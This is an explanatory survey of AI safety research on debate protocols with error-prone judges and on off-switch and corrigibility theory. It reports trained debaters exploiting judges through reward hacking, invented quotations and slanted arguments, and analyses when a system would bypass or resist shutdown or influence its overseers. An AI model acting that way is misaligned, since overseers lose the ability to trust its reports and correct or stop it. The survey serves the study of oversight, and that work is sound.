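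No false claim can win if the assumption holds. Bob could always use his allowance to correct every mistake the judge makes. If Alice wins whatever Bob does, she would also win if he corrected them all, so her claim is true as long as the instructions work for a judge who makes no mistakes. Some true claims also lose, just as a robust shield blocks some safe actions.

If the judge is wrong more often than $\varepsilon$ allows, the guarantee no longer holds. With six wrong answers instead of four, the judge would count 31 primes. Bob can remove five, which leaves 26, so Alice can prove that there are more than 25 when there are exactly 25. Here a slightly wrong $\varepsilon$ leads to a slightly wrong count, but an overseer who reads the debate would see no sign of the error.

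Bob also has to commit in advance to the set of questions on which he might overrule the judge. Each debate ends with a question about one number, so if Bob could wait for that question, he would overrule the judge every time and say he had changed only one answer. But a full list of the questions in his set would be far too long to write down.

Irving solves this by saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start of the debate. Anyone can ask Cliff whether he would overrule the judge on a given question, and Cliff returns to his saved state after each answer, so earlier questions cannot influence later answers. The verifier draws random questions from $\mu$ to check that Cliff does not overrule the judge on too many of them. Alice and Bob then debate, and Bob can change an answer only where Cliff would overrule the judge.

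Cliff may have to work out a great deal before the debate begins, and Irving acknowledges that this could be very hard. Letting Bob build up the set during the debate might help, but different branches of an argument can lead to the same question, so Bob cannot simply divide his allowance among them. Irving also doesn't know how much of the result still holds when the debaters have limited computing power. In that case, the protocol can only cover sets of errors that the debaters can describe efficiently.

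### Which questions count

The protocol depends on the choice of $\mu$. Irving considers two possibilities, the questions people normally encounter and the questions trained debaters end up asking. These may be very different. The judge in the example is wrong about 4% of the numbers from 1 to 100, but a dishonest Alice who wants to inflate the count will steer the debate to 51, 57, 87 or 91 whenever she can, so the judge might be wrong in most debates.

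Using the questions that debaters ask would bring the allowance closer to what happens in debates. Developers can find the distribution of these questions by observing the trained systems. But they would then have to assume that people are rarely wrong about these questions, even though a debater may have picked them because people get them wrong.

The assumption is easier to believe for a broad distribution of ordinary questions, but Bob's allowance may then become too large. Suppose $\mu$ is uniform over the numbers up to a million. An allowance of 5% is then 50,000 numbers, so Bob can overrule the judge on every number from 1 to 100. Alice can no longer prove even that more than 10 of those numbers are prime.

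Wei Dai raised this objection in a comment on Irving's post, using the example of whether a certain computer program ever stops. The answers relevant to one program are a tiny fraction of the answers about all possible programs, so Bob could rewrite all the relevant ones. Dai asked whether Bob gets to choose the set after seeing the question. In the version with Cliff he does, because the question comes before the snapshot. Giving Bob too much power could make the protocol useless, but not unsafe, because Alice then loses.

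Dai also asked how anyone could measure $\varepsilon$ for questions when nobody knows the true answers. Irving replied that more time and expertise can sometimes produce better answers, and that comparing these with ordinary answers gives some information about $\varepsilon$ if $\mu$ is known. In the prime example, people with calculators could check the judge's answers. But the comparison would miss any mistake the experts share.

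Irving's other suggestion was to raise $\varepsilon$ until the system stops making progress on useful tasks, and then lower it a little. He said this option was not "amazing", but he expects to need such compromises. This method finds the largest $\varepsilon$ that still allows useful work, which may be smaller than the true error rate. If useful arguments start to fail when $\varepsilon$ exceeds 5%, developers will choose about 5% whether people are wrong 4% of the time or 20%.

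Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, pointed out that people's error rates also depend on whether they are tired, rushed or being manipulated. A debater that learned to flatter or hurry the judge could therefore raise the error rate after developers had measured it.

### A safety case built on debate

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has worked out what else developers would have to show before relying on debate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does AI research inside a company. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours at a time in a data centre with no outside connection. It then sends back something like a research paper, and the developers reset the data centre. The main danger is that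 the agent sabotages the research, for example by inventing results.

The developers would have to defend four claims:

- Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
- An agent that plays well gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases, $\varepsilon'$.
- Continued training keeps the error rate low while the agent is in use.
- The agent cannot cause a disaster with so few errors.

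The second claim depends on the judge. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to cancel out during training, so they worry only about systematic ones. People cannot judge every debate, so an AI model imitates them. The case therefore requires bounded systematic error both in the human judgements compared with reality and in the model's judgements compared with the human ones.

To support the first limit, developers could compare people's judgements with known answers in a subject such as mathematics. Buhl and colleagues note that the results may not carry over to subjects without known answers, that people may have undiscovered biases, and that it is unclear how much error is acceptable. The model that imitates the judges could also misrepresent them deliberately, perhaps to help the agent it is judging. Buhl and colleagues expect getting good human input to be one of the hardest parts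 of the case. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, part of its research agenda, leaves open whether it would help to give confident judges more weight or let judges discuss a question first.

The fourth claim limits the damage from the errors that remain. Let $\rho$ be the greatest loss that one decision can cause, $k$ the delay before retraining, and $T$ the number of decisions. Buhl and colleagues suggest that the total loss could be limited to the order of

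$$\rho k\sqrt T+\rho\,\varepsilon' T.$$

The first term covers mistakes that retraining corrects, and its share per decision shrinks over time. The second covers mistakes that the training signal does not catch, and it remains at $\rho\varepsilon'$ per decision. The harm therefore grows in proportion to $\varepsilon'$, provided no single decision can do much damage. But $\varepsilon'$ is the error rate of the agent's answers, not the judge's. One false belief, such as the belief that 91 is prime, can spoil every answer that depends on it.

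Errors can also cluster in ways that the average rate barely reflects, as they can in a world model. Suppose the agent makes 1,000 decisions per task, 1% of them wrong on average, and sabotage takes 30 wrong decisions in one task. Independent errors would almost never reach 30 in one task, but a blind spot that affects one task in 100 could produce far more at the same average rate. Buhl and colleagues therefore assume that an agent could coordinate its remaining errors to do as much harm as possible, and require evidence that even this would not be enough for sabotage.

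True statements can also do harm. The sketch lists misleading but accurate claims as a weakness. Holland and colleagues analyse a related weakness, in which a debater with several ways to win can convey extra information through its choice among them, much like a system that picks among acceptable power-grid schedules. The amount of extra information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, even when the verdict is correct.

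Buhl and colleagues conclude that the overall argument is not strong with current techniques. It also covers only low-stakes settings, where a few mistakes are tolerable. A system that could cause a disaster with one action would need a different argument.

### Errors that many judgements share

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers a plan in which AI agents do most of the research on whether the next, more capable AI system is safe. It argues that the result could be convincing but wrong even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. The research involves judgements that people get systematically wrong, such as how much a laboratory test of honesty reveals about behaviour elsewhere. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss.

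Combining the results creates a further problem, because they may all depend on the same mistaken assumption. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next system is safe. If each has a 20% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and that theory has a 10% chance of being false, the chance is at least 10%. Papers by copies of one AI model are especially likely to share such a weakness, since the copies have the same training.

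In most sciences, later experiments eventually expose shared mistakes. In alignment research, the first clear evidence of one might be a dangerous system already in use. Debate could help if it broke a hard judgement into easier ones. But according to Bowkis and colleagues, experts would still disagree on some of the smaller questions, and existing protocols have no satisfactory way to combine uncertain answers that depend on each other. Irving co-wrote both this paper and the original debate proposal.

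### Arguments that can survive wrong answers

Two protocols from 2026 use arguments that don't depend on every answer being right. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes the first, in which Bob wins if Alice's argument is too sensitive to individual steps. Suppose a claim counts as true if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it. If Alice says 66 do, and the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 must be bad, so Bob has about a one in four chance of finding a bad one by picking at random. If Alice says only 50 do, a single bad paper could decide the matter, and Bob can reject her argument as too sensitive.

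The sensitivity, $\rho$, is the reciprocal of the chance that Bob's best sampling method guarantees, so here it is about 4. (This $\rho$ is unrelated to the loss in the safety case.) Alice may have to defend the paper Bob picks with another argument of the same kind. If this continues for $d$ levels, Bob catches a lie with probability at least $\rho^{-d}$. With five levels that is about one in 1,000, so a few thousand debates will usually expose a lie, whereas the full tree would contain 9.5 billion questions. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if its only information about how the judge decides comes from asking the judge questions.

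The proof still defines the judge's answers to the final questions as correct. If a flawed dataset undermines all 66 papers, any paper Bob picks will be bad, but he will lose every time if the judge doesn't recognise the flaw. Scattered mistakes don't break the argument, since the judge would have to be wrong about 17 of the 66 papers to reverse the result. Over five levels, though, mistakes on about one final question in 6,700 are enough to reverse it if they fall in the worst places. A dishonest Alice chooses how to break up the claim, so she can try to make the mistakes fall there.

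Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) point out in *How to Avoid Debate* that debate needs two equally capable systems, one of which must be truthful. Their main protocols use a single system, which proves to a verifier that it has followed a set of instructions correctly. The verifier also checks a small sample of the human answers. This works if the final result stays the same even if up to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the answers are wrong. For example, the claim that there are more than 10 primes from 1 to 100 has this property for $\varepsilon$ up to 14%, because 14 wrong answers could hide at most 14 of the 25 primes, leaving 11.

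Here $\varepsilon$ is a fraction of the questions in the instructions, so nobody has to choose a separate distribution $\mu$. The instructions are also fixed in advance, which prevents the system from steering towards the judge's blind spots. But someone has to write the whole procedure beforehand, whereas Alice can develop her argument during the debate. To make a procedure tolerate errors, Chen and colleagues suggest rephrasing questions or taking a majority vote of several people, either of which could remove accidental mistakes but not shared ones.

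## Debate: experiments with judges who make systematic errors

Proofs about debate assume a limit on how often the judge is wrong. Experiments can show what leads judges to wrong verdicts and whether a debater could cause them. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge debates about detective stories. One side sometimes argued manipulatively.

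### Slanted arguments

Each of the four stories has a known culprit. One AI debater accused the culprit, and the other accused an innocent suspect whom many readers of the story had blamed. Participants had not read the story, so they had to identify the culprit from six short speeches. They earned a bonus for a correct answer.

The researchers generated one plain debate for each story and 64 slanted versions, for a total of 68. In a slanted version, one side used one of four techniques:

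- Anchoring: it kept returning to a fact from its opening speech.
- Verbosity: it spoke at greater length and added another reason.
- Jargon: it described ordinary facts in legal or forensic terms.
- Fallacies: it used faulty reasoning, such as a false choice between two options.

Half of the slanted versions favoured the correct side and half the wrong one, so the slanted side would win about 50% of the time if slant made no difference. It won 59% of the time, a shift of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity. Each estimate is based on about 75 people, and none is statistically significant on its own.

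The design may exaggerate the effect. Before showing a slanted debate to people, the researchers tried it on six AI models and kept it only if at least one model switched to the slanted side and none switched away. The opponent's speeches were the same as in the plain version, so the opponent could never point out the trick. This makes the study better evidence about judges than about the full protocol. A longer argument with an additional point might also persuade someone for good reasons.

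On the other hand, the debaters only followed instructions to argue in a certain style. A debater trained against human judges might have found techniques that work better than these four.

Participants were poor at noticing the slant. After giving their verdicts, 55% of those who had read a slanted debate reported some bias, but so did 49% of those who had read a plain one. Only 30% correctly identified the slanted side. These participants chose that side less often than the others (48% against 63%), but they were no better at finding the culprit. People familiar with the technique were no better at resisting it, and the most confident participants were right less than half the time. An overseer who asked these judges whether someone had manipulated them, or how sure they were, would have learned little.

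### Speaking order

Participants were right 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In the plain debates, the figures were 75% and 32%. This gap is much larger than the effect of slant, but it may not be due to speaking order. The order never changed within a story, so the comparison is between two stories and two others, and the stories in which the correct side spoke second could have been harder. Among participants who explained their verdicts, 72% and 66% were right about the two stories in which the correct side spoke first, and 51% and 29% about the other two.

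In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), Carro, Mester and colleagues found the opposite effect, an advantage for the second speaker, when AI models were the judges. Developers can largely prevent either effect, though they have no equally simple remedy for slanted language. For their 2026 experiments, Carro and colleagues had both debaters write at the same time and produced every debate in both orders.

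Participants in the detective study were right about only 51% of the plain debates, which is no better than guessing. Because the true side had almost no advantage even without slant, the study doesn't show how well slant would work against a clearly stronger case.

### Judges who start out wrong

Other experiments test whether debate can correct a mistake the judge already believes. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged claims that the researchers could check against scientific papers, for example that cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical masks. Each person gave an answer, questioned two AI debaters over three rounds, and then answered again. In other sessions, known as consultancy, the person talked to a single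 AI adviser that argued for an assigned answer, which was correct about half the time.

Carro and colleagues ran a similar comparison in a study with 507 people. They chose ten scientific and technological subjects unfamiliar to most people, and made sure that about half the judges began with a false general belief. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will probably misjudge a claim about American policy towards them in the 1970s. Each participant judged one debate, whereas Rahman and colleagues' participants judged several.

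| Experiment | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues, single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

In both studies, judges became more accurate after a debate but not after talking to a single adviser. Rahman and colleagues' results suggest that this is because an opponent makes judges less likely to abandon a right answer. When a judge started with the right answer and a single adviser argued for the wrong one, the judge gave up the right answer about half the time. Among judges with mainstream views, 23% of sessions with a single adviser changed a right answer into a wrong one, compared with 9% of debates.

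Sceptics' accuracy rose from 62% to 69% with debate, as large a gain as people with mainstream views made. But sceptics also improved with a single adviser (consultancy), and debate's final lead of 4.7 points over consultancy could be due to chance. Debate was also less effective when judges were confident in a wrong answer, leading them to the right one only a third of the time. It may therefore often fail to correct the confident, widely shared mistakes that larger juries also miss.

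Carro and colleagues' percentages imply that 92 people judged the debates, and that 15 more of them were right after the debate than before it. The debate group began about ten points below the consultancy group, and the final nine-point gap could easily be due to chance in groups of this size. The study is therefore stronger evidence that debate corrects judges' mistakes than that it beats consultancy.

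Combining judges' verdicts improved accuracy. When the researchers grouped people's answers and gave confident judges more weight, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debates to 65.3% after them. Letting people discuss a debate with each other brought no further improvement. Confidence was informative, unlike in the detective study. Judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges.

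These gains do not contradict the detective study, because Rahman and Carro compared judges before and after a debate, while Liu compared a plain debate with a slanted one. A debate can make judges more accurate, and a slant towards the wrong answer can still reduce that gain.

### What an AI judge already knows

Carro and colleagues also gave the same kind of task to several AI models less capable than the debaters. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance, and the accuracy of the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%.

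The researchers also told some models to hold a true or a false general belief. The debates strengthened Claude Sonnet 4's assigned belief in both cases, as its accuracy fell from 13% to 8% with a false belief and rose from 91% to 93% with a true one. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with a false belief rose from 4% to 20%. These results are hard to interpret, partly because the instructions told a model to answer from its assigned perspective but also to change its mind if the arguments were strong enough. Some models may have given priority to the assigned perspective.

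Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge new information. The AI judges probably had little to gain because they already knew many of the facts, while most people did not know them. Earlier experiments fit this explanation. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), human debaters argued about a text that the judge could not read, and judges reached better verdicts with debate than with consultancy. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used AI debaters with access to science-fiction stories. Human judges, who had not read the stories, reached up to 88% accuracy and did better than AI judges.

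Khan and colleagues also found that more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts. When judges heard from a single adviser, stronger advisers led to less accurate verdicts. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) note in *Confirmation bias* that judges agreed more often with stronger advisers, even when those advisers were wrong.

Debate loses much of its advantage when the judge can see everything the debaters see. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found in 2024 that debate did not consistently beat asking the judge directly in this setting. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found that a critic helped only if it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

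AI judges are not always worse than people. In Rahman and colleagues' study, where debaters could cite scientific sources, AI judges imitating particular kinds of people were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for human judges. Whether debate helps a judge seems to depend more on what the judge lacks and what the debaters can supply than on whether the judge is a person or a model.

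A panel of differing AI judges can correct some errors, unlike a panel of similar ones. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, the accuracy of seven judges drawn from different models and given different personas rose from 58% to 64% when they discussed a debate. In panels of copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones.

### Debaters that train to win

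In all of these experiments except some earlier work on persuasiveness, the debaters gained nothing from exploiting the judge. Training changes this because it reinforces whatever behavior wins debates. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported the first case in which training debaters made the judge more accurate. The debaters argued for assigned answers to reading comprehension questions.

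In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when training also affects the answers. Alice solves a mathematics problem, Bob criticises her solution, and a weaker AI model judges whether her final answer is correct. The judge votes eight times. If six votes favour Alice, she receives a reward of 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25. The same model plays both debaters and learns from both roles, while the judge never changes. The researchers kept an answer key out of this training so they could measure how often the judge rewarded wrong answers.

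When Alice was also trained without a critic, her rewards kept rising while her accuracy eventually fell. An overseer without the answer key would have seen only the rising rewards. Alice learned to insert text that imitated the judge or Bob, and by 30% of the way through training she did so in about 90% of her solutions. The judge's own analysis shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

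With Bob as critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer. Alice reached 74.7% accuracy, compared with a peak of 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers trained her on the answer key. More importantly, her accuracy did not collapse with further training. Without a critic, developers would have to stop training when her accuracy peaked, and they could not identify that point in a task without known answers.

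This result depended on a limit on the length of Bob's criticism. In early trials without a limit, Bob wrote more and more and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured longer replies. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but they also kept Bob from explaining subtle errors in full. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

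Bob was told to confirm correct solutions, but his reward was higher when the judge rejected them. He often conceded early in training but rarely did so later, so the instruction was not enough to keep him honest. With a weaker judge, limited to short answers without prior reasoning, Bob invented quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the question. Letting Alice reply made the weakened judge more reliable, and her accuracy nearly matched the level reached with the normal judge.

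In another test, the researchers used the answer key to reward Bob. He learned to tell whether Alice's solutions were correct, but when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the right verdict, he improved only slowly. So a critic may know whether a solution is correct and still fail to convince the judge.

### When a small bias changes what training rewards

The effect of a biased judge on training depends on how large an advantage honest answers have. Suppose a slant adds 8.6 percentage points to the chance of winning, as it did on average in the detective study, and only the dishonest side uses it. If honest answers win 70% of debates without the slant, they still win 61.4% with it, and honesty remains the better strategy. If they win 55% without the slant, they win only 46.4% with it, and training will favour dishonest answers.

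The switch comes at 58.6%. Rahman and colleagues' human judges chose the correct side 70.1% of the time, well above this point, while Carro and colleagues' judges did so 57.6% of the time, just below it. The slant effect may differ in size for these judges, but the comparison shows how close a useful debate can be to rewarding the wrong side. An honest debater could also use a slant, and the two slants might cancel out, but Liu and colleagues never tested a debate with two slanted sides.

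An average shift can also hide large differences between debates. If the sides are otherwise evenly matched, a slant that guarantees victory in about one debate in six and does nothing in the rest produces the same shift of 8.6 points. A debater that learned to recognise those debates, or steer towards them, would gain much more than the average suggests. The detective study had fewer than five people judging each slanted debate, which is too few to distinguish this case from a small effect in every debate.

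The study also cannot show whether harm grows gradually, because each side's argument was either slanted or not. Carro and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their work. Their debaters defended fixed statements, so the results show average performance, not what happens when a debater looks for claims the judge is likely to get wrong.

Kenton and colleagues' design comes closest to testing for collapse, since it tracks the judge's reliability as the players learn. Without a critic, reliability declined steadily, and with an unrestricted critic, Bob quickly came to dominate. An overseer would at least be able to tell from Bob's near-total success that something was wrong, whereas Alice's rising rewards looked like progress. In another experiment with fewer training problems, the ability to persuade the judge carried over to new problems better than the ability to solve them. Kenton and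 colleagues suggest this is because players can exploit the same weakness in a judge on many questions, while each problem may need different mathematics.

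## Deference to shutdown from uncertainty about human preferences

People who have approved a dangerous AI system by mistake can still switch it off if the system lets them. Corrigibility is a system's disposition to accept correction and shutdown without resisting or manipulating anyone. A system with a fixed goal has a reason to resist, because it usually can't achieve the goal once it is off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell and his colleagues propose that the system instead try to satisfy human preferences while remaining unsure what they are. If someone reaches for the off switch, the system can treat this as evidence that its plan is bad.

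### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, turn this idea into a game between a human and a robot. The robot is considering an action worth $U$ to the human. The human knows $U$, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and can do one of three things:

- Act at once and bypass the off switch, which yields $U$.
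- Switch itself off, which yields 0.
- Propose the action and wait. The human then allows it, which yields $U$, or presses the switch, which yields 0.

The robot's payoff is the same as the human's. A rational human allows the action only if $U$ is at least zero, so waiting is worth $\mathbb E[\max(U,0)]$. The better of the other two options is worth $\max(\mathbb E[U],0)$. The robot's incentive to defer is the difference:

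$$\Delta=\mathbb E[\max(U,0)]-\max(\mathbb E[U],0)$$

This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

Suppose a household robot is about to throw away its owner's stack of magazines. It is 90% sure that the owner wants the space, in which case throwing them away is worth 10. Otherwise the owner wants to keep them, and throwing them away is worth −20. Throwing them away without asking is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 on average. Asking first is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, because the owner will stop the robot if they want to keep the magazines.

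The robot defers only because the owner's decision depends on $U$. If the owner pressed the switch at random, waiting would never be better than both acting and switching off.

### An owner who makes mistakes

Now suppose the owner makes the wrong decision with probability $e$, whether the action is good or bad. Asking is then worth 9(1 − $e$) − 2$e$, or 9 − 11$e$. This falls below 7 when $e$ is more than 2/11, or about 18%. A robot that thinks its owner errs more often than that will throw the magazines away without asking.

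Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extend the analysis to any belief about $U$ and any pattern of human error. They misprint the resulting condition in a corollary, but it follows from the expected values in their proof. The robot should act without asking if

$$p_+\,(1-r_+)\,g\;>\;p_-\,r_-\,\ell.$$

Here $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the probabilities that the action is good or bad, $g$ is the average gain if it is good, and $\ell$ is the average loss if it is bad. The human judges good actions correctly with probability $r_+$ and bad ones with probability $r_-$. The robot bypasses the human if the expected gain from good actions that the human would wrongly block exceeds the expected harm that the human would prevent.

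So wrongly approving bad actions is never enough by itself to make the robot bypass its owner, but wrongly blocking good ones can be. If the owner stops every bad action but also a quarter of the good ones, the left side is 2.25 and the right side is 2, so the robot won't ask the owner.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reach a similar result for a human who follows the Boltzmann model of noisy choice. If the robot's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, then

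$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb E[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\Pr(C).$$

The function $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the human allows an action worth $U$, and its slope $\pi'$ measures how strongly the decision depends on that value. $\Pr(C)$ is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to defer when it is more uncertain, and less when the human makes more errors. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think a robot should sometimes bypass the human. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch.

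Whether the robot chooses correctly between asking and acting depends on its own estimates. Suppose the true odds that the owner wants the magazines gone are even, and the owner errs 5% of the time. Throwing them away is then worth −5 on average, and asking is worth 4.25. A robot that wrongly thinks the owner is 90% likely to want them gone, but knows the true error rate, still asks. If it also believes that the owner errs 20% of the time, it values asking at 6.8 and acting at 7, so it acts, and the owner learns of the mistake only after the magazines are gone. The robot expects acting to be 0.2 better than asking, but it is actually 9.25 worse on average.

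### A mistake outside the robot's uncertainty

That robot at least considered that its owner might want the magazines. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines systems that are uncertain about one thing and wrong about another. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is the general framework behind the off-switch game. In CIRL, a human and a robot share a reward function that only the human fully knows.

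In Carey's example, a risky action is worth $2-52\theta$ and a safe one is always worth 1. The parameter $\theta$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and only the human knows which. In 10% of systems, a programmer has made a sign error, so the system calculates the risky action's worth as $2+52\theta$.

| | $\theta=0$ | $\theta=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| True value of the risky action | 2 | −50 |
| Value a faulty system calculates | 2 | 54 |
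| Value of the safe action | 1 | 1 |

A correct system's best action depends on $\theta$, so it takes the human's orders into account. A faulty system assigns the risky action a value of either 2 or 54, both of which are greater than 1. Nothing it could learn about $\theta$ would change its choice, so it takes the risky action whatever the human orders.

In 5% of cases the system is faulty and $\theta$ is 1. The human then loses 50, which contributes −2.5 to the average. Since the human can never earn more than 2, the average is negative whatever orders the human gives, and is −1.05 at best.

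Adding a shutdown command does not help. Suppose the human can give the command after the faulty system has started on the risky course but before any harm occurs, and that shutting down is worth 0. The system still expects 2 or 54 from continuing, so it ignores the command, and the contribution of −2.5 remains.

If the designers instead hard-code the system to obey the command regardless of its own calculations, the human can order the safe action first and then shut down any system that disobeys. The 90% of systems that work correctly yield 1 each and the faulty ones yield 0, for an average of 0.9.

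The failure returns if the system can reach the same outcome by a route on which the human can't give the command. A faulty system can predict that it would have to obey the command, so it takes that route, and the result is again −2.5. Carey also considers rewarding the system for shutting down. A large reward makes correct systems shut down too, so the human gains nothing. A reward equal to what the system would expect from continuing works if avoiding the button leaves the system slightly worse off, but fails if avoiding it leaves the system slightly better off. Designs that separate shutdown from learned values face the same difficulty.

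This is consistent with the theorem of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, which assumes that the robot's beliefs about $U$ are correct. Carey's example shows only that such failures are possible, and a sign error is an unusually damaging mistake. But Carey argues that a wrong prior or discount rate could have similar effects. People need a shutdown button mainly when the designers have made a mistake, so a button that works only if they have made none offers little protection.

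### Obeying orders or inferring what people want

A robot that takes orders faces a similar choice between obeying and acting on its own estimate of what its owner wants. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) prove in *Should Robots be Obedient?* that a robot with a correct model of its owner's preferences and errors does at least as well, on average, by acting on its best estimate as by always obeying. It does better if the owner sometimes gives the wrong order. This advantage comes only from disobeying, so as the robot learns, it obeys less and less, until it follows only the orders that are best for the owner.

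A wrong model can reverse the advantage. Suppose a robot assumes that its owner chooses coffee purely by price, but doesn't know whether the owner prefers cheap or expensive coffee. The owner orders the middle-priced of three coffees because it tastes best. Under the robot's model, the owner's favorite must be either the cheapest or the most expensive, so the robot concludes that the order was a mistake and brings something else.

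In simulations, Milli and colleagues found that robots whose models left out features that mattered obeyed less than they should have, and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more than robots with the correct model, and in the long run still gained as much as possible from acting on their own estimates. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring towards a more complex model.

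They also found that a simpler robot can be more robust than the theoretically best one. The theoretically best robot weighs the owner's orders against a prior, so a wrong belief about how often the owner errs can change what it does. The simpler robot ignores the prior and uses maximum likelihood, picking the preferences that make the orders most probable. If it misjudges how often the owner errs, all its estimates grow or shrink by the same factor, so its actions stay the same. It is also at least as willing as any other robot of this type to follow the owner's first order.

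This willingness can be used to test for missing features. The maximum-likelihood robot should be able to explain almost any single order, so Milli and colleagues had it obey ten orders and count how many it would have followed had each come first. If the share was too low, it kept obeying indefinitely. In simulations, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and equally well when they were not. The coffee robot would find that it wanted to overrule its owner every time the owner chose the middle-priced coffee, so it would keep obeying. Unlike the coin learner, it becomes more cautious when its model is wrong.

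Carey describes an error that this test would miss. Suppose the robot can't distinguish decaffeinated coffee from regular, and the owner always orders decaffeinated. The robot records every order as "coffee", predicts the orders perfectly and passes the test. It then brings regular coffee every day. If it instead confused continuing with shutting down, it could pass the test and then ignore every command to shut down.

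### When the robot has learned enough

In the off-switch game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about $U$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn from them, and then decide for itself. Suppose the household robot could find out exactly what its owner wants by reading the owner's letters. Reading them and then acting would be worth 9, whereas asking an owner who errs 5% of the time is worth 8.45.

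*Problem of fully updated deference*, from Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, turned this into a general objection. Suppose an AI system is unsure which of several utility functions is the right one and believes that people know. It then has some reason to let them shut it down. But it would do better to observe people until it has learned what they know, and then act on that knowledge itself. After that it has no reason to defer. If it can foresee this, it has a reason to avoid shutdown now, because it could pursue the right utility function better after learning more.

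Making the uncertainty impossible to resolve would not make a system defer to shutdown. A system that expects to learn nothing more about its goal averages over the possibilities and treats the average as a fixed goal. For example, a system that can't find out whether people want paperclips or staples could fill half the universe with each. It would expect this to be better than anything people would do if they switched it off.

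If the system has learned the right values, its independence does no harm. The article accepts that designers with a prior that reliably led to those values could simply let the system learn and act. A prior that leads to the wrong values is dangerous because the system, like the coin learner, may become more confident in them as data accumulate and so lose its reason to defer. The argument applies most clearly to systems that can learn nearly everything people could tell them, and is weaker for a system that still depends on people for important information.

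*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) similarly distinguishes systems that consider their goal settled from systems that are uncertain about it. A system that considers its goal settled has a reason to make human intervention less likely, even if that goal is human welfare, and it could do so by influencing its overseers without hurting anyone. An uncertain system has the opposite incentive, but only if its uncertainty is well calibrated and its overseers are rational enough.

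### When each side knows something the other does not

The human in the original game always knows whether the action is good. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In one example, a person wants to delete some files with an AI assistant's help. The person knows whether their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether its code suits the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

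| Operating system | Value of running legacy code | Value of running modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person has to decide without knowing which code it has. The person's best policy is to allow the code only on version 2.0, which is worth 1 on average. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs legacy code immediately and asks only about modern code, because the person can then infer from being asked that the code is modern. No other arrangement does as well, so even a perfectly rational person who shares the assistant's goals is better off if the assistant sometimes acts without asking.

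Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant can always defer without loss if the person knows everything it knows. If the assistant knows everything the person knows, it never needs to defer. This second result formalizes the argument about full updating.

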